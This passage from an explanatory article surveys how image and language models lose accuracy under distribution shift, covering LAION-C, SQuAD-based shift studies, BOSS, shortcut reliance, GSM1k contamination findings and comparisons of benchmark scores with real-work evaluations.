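| Luminance checkerboard: squares become lighter or darker | 97.2% | 80.1% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
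| Geometric shapes cover much of the object | 81.0% | 54.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers: small patches of other pictures cover much of the object | 53.4% | 36.5% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 67.5% | 54.1% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

Li and colleagues write that people used to outperform models, but the best models now match or outperform the best people. EVA-G's lead comes mainly from the last three distortions. Stickers and shapes hide between 62% and 93% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on the visible background. People had little time to look for such clues. Many of the models also had the advantage of having learned ImageNet's typical backgrounds in training. The comparison therefore shows that the best models are accurate under odd distortions, but not that they recognize objects as people do. Models and people also tended to fail on different images.

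A fine-tuning experiment separates the difficulty of distorted images from a model's unfamiliarity with them, much as Koh and colleagues recommend. A large CLIP-based model scored 99.8% on undistorted images of LAION-C's 16 classes and about 57% on LAION-C itself, a loss of 43 points. After training on 336,000 images with the same distortions, it scored 99.2% on the undistorted images and about 88% on LAION-C. Unfamiliarity with the distortions therefore caused roughly 31 of the 43 points of loss, and the rest may reflect information that the distortions destroyed.

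Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can also score very differently on LAION-C. A ConvNeXt with 87.6% accuracy on ImageNet scored 42.3% on LAION-C, while a vision transformer with 88.3% scored 57.8%. The published table doesn't include SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder or DINOv3. Robustness to synthetic changes has been a weak guide to robustness under natural shifts, so these scores don't reliably predict how much accuracy a model will lose on images from a new camera or hospital.

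### Objects without their usual neighbors

*Stranger Things* (2026) introduces STRANGE-Bench, which measures how much accuracy falls when objects appear without the things that normally surround them. With a standard linear probe, accuracy fell by 19.3 points for the first DINO model, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3, although each generation had more pretraining data than the last. The generations also differ in training method, so the extra data may not have caused the larger drops.

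Much of the loss came from the pictures used to train the probe. When the researchers pasted objects into other scenes before training the probe, DINOv3's gap fell to between 6.0 and 9.2 points, depending on the method. They suggest the rest may come from the pretrained features, where a linear classifier can't separate an object from its usual neighbors.

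## Language models: new text sources, fresh test questions and real work

Researchers have measured similar losses on text. The closest counterpart to the image experiments is *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020), which tested models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. The standard test at the time, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), takes all its passages from Wikipedia. The researchers built new tests the same way, using passages from four sources: other Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

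### One recipe, four sources of text

The team matched SQuAD's passage lengths and paid crowd workers to write and answer questions under nearly the same instructions. The only deliberate change was the source of the text. The team then tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new questions.

The score is F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "seven brown eggs" and the model answers "brown eggs", its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. For comparison, some of the paper's authors answered about 1,000 questions from each set. They averaged 95.1 on the original questions, level with the best model.

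| Source of new passages | Average drop for models, in F1 points | Drop for people | Slope of fitted line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The small drop on new Wikipedia passages suggests that years of competition on SQuAD barely inflated the scores. It also shows that using new crowd workers changed the test very little, so the much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon must come mainly from the text. Human scores fell almost as much on new Wikipedia passages as on Amazon reviews, which means that unfamiliar text had almost no effect on them.

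On Amazon reviews, an early model called BiDAF fell 21.0 points, from 77.2 to 56.2, while a version of XLNet, one of the strongest models of 2020, fell 9.2 points, from 94.9 to 85.7. The two drops are nearly equal on the probit scale (0.59 and 0.57), so the smaller drop in points isn't clear evidence that the best models handle the reviews better. Years of progress had raised scores on the original test and the reviews together, as on many image benchmarks.

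Miller and colleagues couldn't determine what makes Reddit and Amazon text hard. About a fifth of the questions they sampled from those sources required world knowledge to match differently worded phrases, compared with 8% in SQuAD. But reweighting the models' SQuAD scores to reflect the new mix of reasoning types predicted almost none of the drop in scores. The mix of answer types and the grammatical distance between question and answer explained only a small part of it.

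Training on more datasets helped some models. In one contest, entrants trained models on six question-answering datasets. The best entry scored well above the fitted line on Reddit and Amazon, though still below people. Many other entries stayed close to the line.

### Models that answer from a prompt

Most of those models had trained on SQuAD's many thousands of examples. Larger language models can attempt the task with only a few examples or none. In zero-shot use, the model receives only the passage and the question. In-context learning adds a few solved examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

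*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches across more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. SQuAD was the in-distribution test, and 15 other datasets served as the new data. Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend regardless of architecture. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, size was not strongly related to effective robustness, and two training methods designed to improve robustness brought no noticeable gain.

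Zero-shot models, models using in-context learning, and models fine-tuned on a few examples to write out the answer all lay above the trend. Models fine-tuned on equally few examples to mark where the answer starts and ends stayed close to it. The best in-context model matched the best fine-tuned model on the new datasets, although it scored more than ten points lower on SQuAD. Fine-tuning some GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 reduced their effective robustness, much as fine-tuning reduces CLIP's.

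In that comparison, the two best models scored about the same on the new data, so it does not show that prompting is the better choice. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the better choice depended on the task. Its benchmark, BOSS, has one training dataset and three new ones for each of five language tasks. The table compares smaller fine-tuned models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, whose prompt included a few examples from the training dataset. The first three rows give accuracy and the others F1.

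| Training data → new data | Fine-tuned model, ID / OOD | Prompted model, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: Amazon reviews → tweets | 90.9 / 49.9 | 84.6 / 68.9 |
| Sentiment: Amazon reviews → movie reviews | 90.9 / 75.2 | 84.6 / 77.2 |
| Whether one text implies another: mixed sources → contracts | 89.4 / 37.1 | 71.2 / 55.3 |
| Finding names: Wikipedia → Reuters news | 79.9 / 69.1 | 48.6 / 57.1 |
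| Questions: Wikipedia → CNN news | 93.1 / 63.8 | 82.3 / 54.8 |
| Questions: Wikipedia → *Jeopardy!* questions with search results | 93.1 / 37.5 | 82.3 / 69.6 |

The prompted model was behind on all five training distributions but ahead on nine of the 15 new datasets. These drops are larger than a typical user should expect, because Yuan and colleagues favored datasets that caused the largest losses. Some of the 15 also contain adversarial or machine-written text, so not every shift is natural. Accuracy can also vary with the prompt. LLaMA-7B, a small open model, scored 68.2% on the contracts with instructions alone and 19.3% with examples added.

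On most of the sentiment, name-finding and toxicity datasets in BOSS, the new score rose steadily with the original one. For one pair of text-implication datasets, it fell and then rose. The new accuracies for that pair all lay between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so the V shape may be weak evidence about useful models. The new score clearly fell as the original rose in only one case, where an automated attack on a toxicity classifier had produced the new comments.

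### Do these tests expose shortcuts?

A model can do well on a second dataset by using the same shortcut that worked on the first. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested whether scores on new question-answering datasets reveal such shortcuts. They looked at five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, in popular models trained on SQuAD and several models they trained themselves.

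For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it can solve and those it can't, then measured the relative fall in a model's accuracy from the first group to the second. This gave one ranking of the models, from least to most reliant on shortcuts. Accuracy on each dataset gave another. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

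Without ties, a τ of 0.70 means that the two rankings put 85% of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0 means that they do so for half.

| Dataset used for testing | τ with average shortcut ranking | Average fall without shortcuts for a model trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
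| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

The paper also gives slightly higher figures for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.87 and 0.78. A developer would learn almost nothing about a model's reliance on these shortcuts from its NaturalQuestions score, and would do better to use the ordinary SQuAD test. SearchQA, the source of the *Jeopardy!* questions in BOSS, is little better than NaturalQuestions for this purpose. Models trained on the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, some far more than the SQuAD model did, so the datasets evidently share them.

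This comparison favors SQuAD because Štefánik and colleagues measured both accuracy and shortcut use on its validation questions. The study also covers few models and only previously known shortcuts.

### When no test set is clearly in-distribution

A model trained on SQuAD has an obvious in-distribution (ID) test, but general language models train on vast text collections that their developers often don't disclose, so it is unclear, as with CLIP, which test set should supply the ID accuracy. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which of their datasets were new to the large models. They considered a shift certain only for data published after a model's training data ended.

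Public test questions may be in a model's training data, along with their answers. In the SQuAD study, three models had trained on the public development set, and their scores on it were unusually high compared with their scores on the hidden test set. Researchers need either the training data or a hidden test set to check for this.

A lower score on newly written questions can then mean that the model had memorized old answers, that the new questions are harder, or that they differ in some other way the model handles badly. A simple calculation shows how memorization alone behaves. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of questions by itself and has memorized the answers to a random share *m* of the old test. Its old score is m + (1 − m)a and its new score is a, so

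drop = m(1 − a).

A model that has memorized a fifth of the test answers loses ten points on fresh questions if it can solve half of them without memorization, but only one point if it can solve 95%. A strong model can therefore show almost no drop even if it has seen many of the answers. If the fresh questions are harder, scores should also fall for models that have memorized nothing, and usually for people.

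### Rewriting a school arithmetic test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, followed the approach of ImageNetV2 to create a new version of GSM8k, a well-known public test. GSM8k contains word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The new version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

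Writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one with a given number of solution steps, so that the mix of steps would match the original. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed more until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8k, since large numbers can cause language models to make mistakes.

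The two tests seem about equally hard for people. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. When other annotators had to find the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8k, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The team also tested two models from before GSM8k's publication and found little difference, but this check is weak because GPT-2 XL solved less than 1% of either set, which left no room for a visible drop.

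The next table shows ten of the 63 models. The standard prompt included five solved GSM8k problems. An alternative prompt used other examples and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
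| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | 0.1 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo score nearly the same on the public test, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scores six points higher on the new one. Harder questions can't easily explain this difference, because both models answered the same ones. Even so, the models with large drops had learned more than a list of answers. Phi-2, for example, solved half of the new problems, while Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many weights, solved 54%.

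Individual models' results depend heavily on the prompt. With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models did worse on GSM1k by more than sampling error would usually explain (a z-score above 1.96), and two did better by as much. With the alternative prompt, 12 did worse and one did better. Only five models had a drop that large with both prompts. Changing the prompt turned a three-point gain for DeepSeek's math model into a six-point drop and raised its GSM8k score from 18.7% to 76.0%. The automatic grader marks correct answers as wrong if they don't follow the expected format, which may account for much of that jump. The pattern of which model families are affected is therefore more reliable than any one model's figure.

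### Evidence of memorization

To look for memorization, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model considered the text of the GSM8k test. For a text x with c characters, they computed

(1/c) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_<i),

where p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of text after reading what comes before it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on.

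Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8k's text also tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract calls this number r², but the main text calls it the correlation itself. If the main text is right, the probability of the text accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of the drops.

Several exceptions also suggest that copied questions are not the whole cause. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops in accuracy, yet it assigned the test text a relatively low probability. Its training used a second model to judge solution steps, and the team suspects that information about GSM8k's solutions leaked through that model. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability but had almost no drop. Their developers had published the training data and found a very small number of GSM8k problems in it. Developers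 can also fit a model to a test without copying its questions, by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version scores best.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had small drops because they can solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. Their developers could also have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, but Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and a developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models.

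The formula for the drop supports their caution about ruling out memorization. GPT-4o's drop of 0.2 points has a 95% margin of roughly two points either way. If the questions were equally hard and memorization were the only cause, a drop at the top of that range would mean GPT-4o had memorized the answers to about 30% of GSM8k. The result is also compatible with no memorization.

### From 2024 models to current ones

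The GSM1k results end in July 2024, before the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether the drops have since shrunk. Running the same test on current models would provide little evidence. A model that can solve 98% of the problems and has memorized a fifth of the old answers would lose 0.4 points on GSM1k, less than the sampling error on 1,205 questions. The team had also committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025, and models could train on it after its release. A useful repeat would score the same models on a public and a private set of harder problems, matched in difficulty.

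Newer private tests often lack a matching public test. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests programming agents on ten tasks from codebases licensed from other businesses and not available on the public internet. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result, at 38.8%. Without matched public tasks, we can't calculate a drop in accuracy or tell whether agents failed because the code was unfamiliar or because it was difficult.

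In the test, eight combinations of model and software each attempted ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 scored runs. Repeating a task gives a better estimate of how reliably an agent completes it, but ten tasks remain a small sample of what programmers do.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared models' benchmark scores with how well they do its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons the two may differ. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use tools.

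The October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, with an average of 65% against the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The next versions scored further apart. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

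This resembles a comparison of effective robustness, but the index and the grades use different scales, so the difference between them is meaningless. Two models are also too few to establish a trend line, and the lower one may be typical for its index score.

A sample of about 11 tasks, the number in the October round, can support only a rough comparison. Let s be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the two models' scores. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is then about

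17 ± 2.23 · s/√11.

The interval excludes zero only if s is below about 25 points, and tasks as different as graphic design and research planning could easily produce more variation than that. If we count only which model did better on each task, one model would have to win at least ten of the 11 for the difference to be significant in a conventional two-sided test. The calculation also treats the tasks as a random sample, but they all come from one research organization, Epoch, so even a firm result would apply mainly to work like Epoch's.

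Models that tie on the index can also differ in ways that matter for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores for the earlier versions of the two models: 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. If most tasks at a workplace resemble one of these fields, the score for that field may predict results there better than the overall index.

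The two newer models rank in the opposite order on a larger set of professional tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, though they rate it poorly at software engineering. The larger sample reduces the influence of any single task, but GDPx's makers chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable. Their ranking and Epoch's can both be accurate for the work they sampled, but neither shows which model will do better in other fields.
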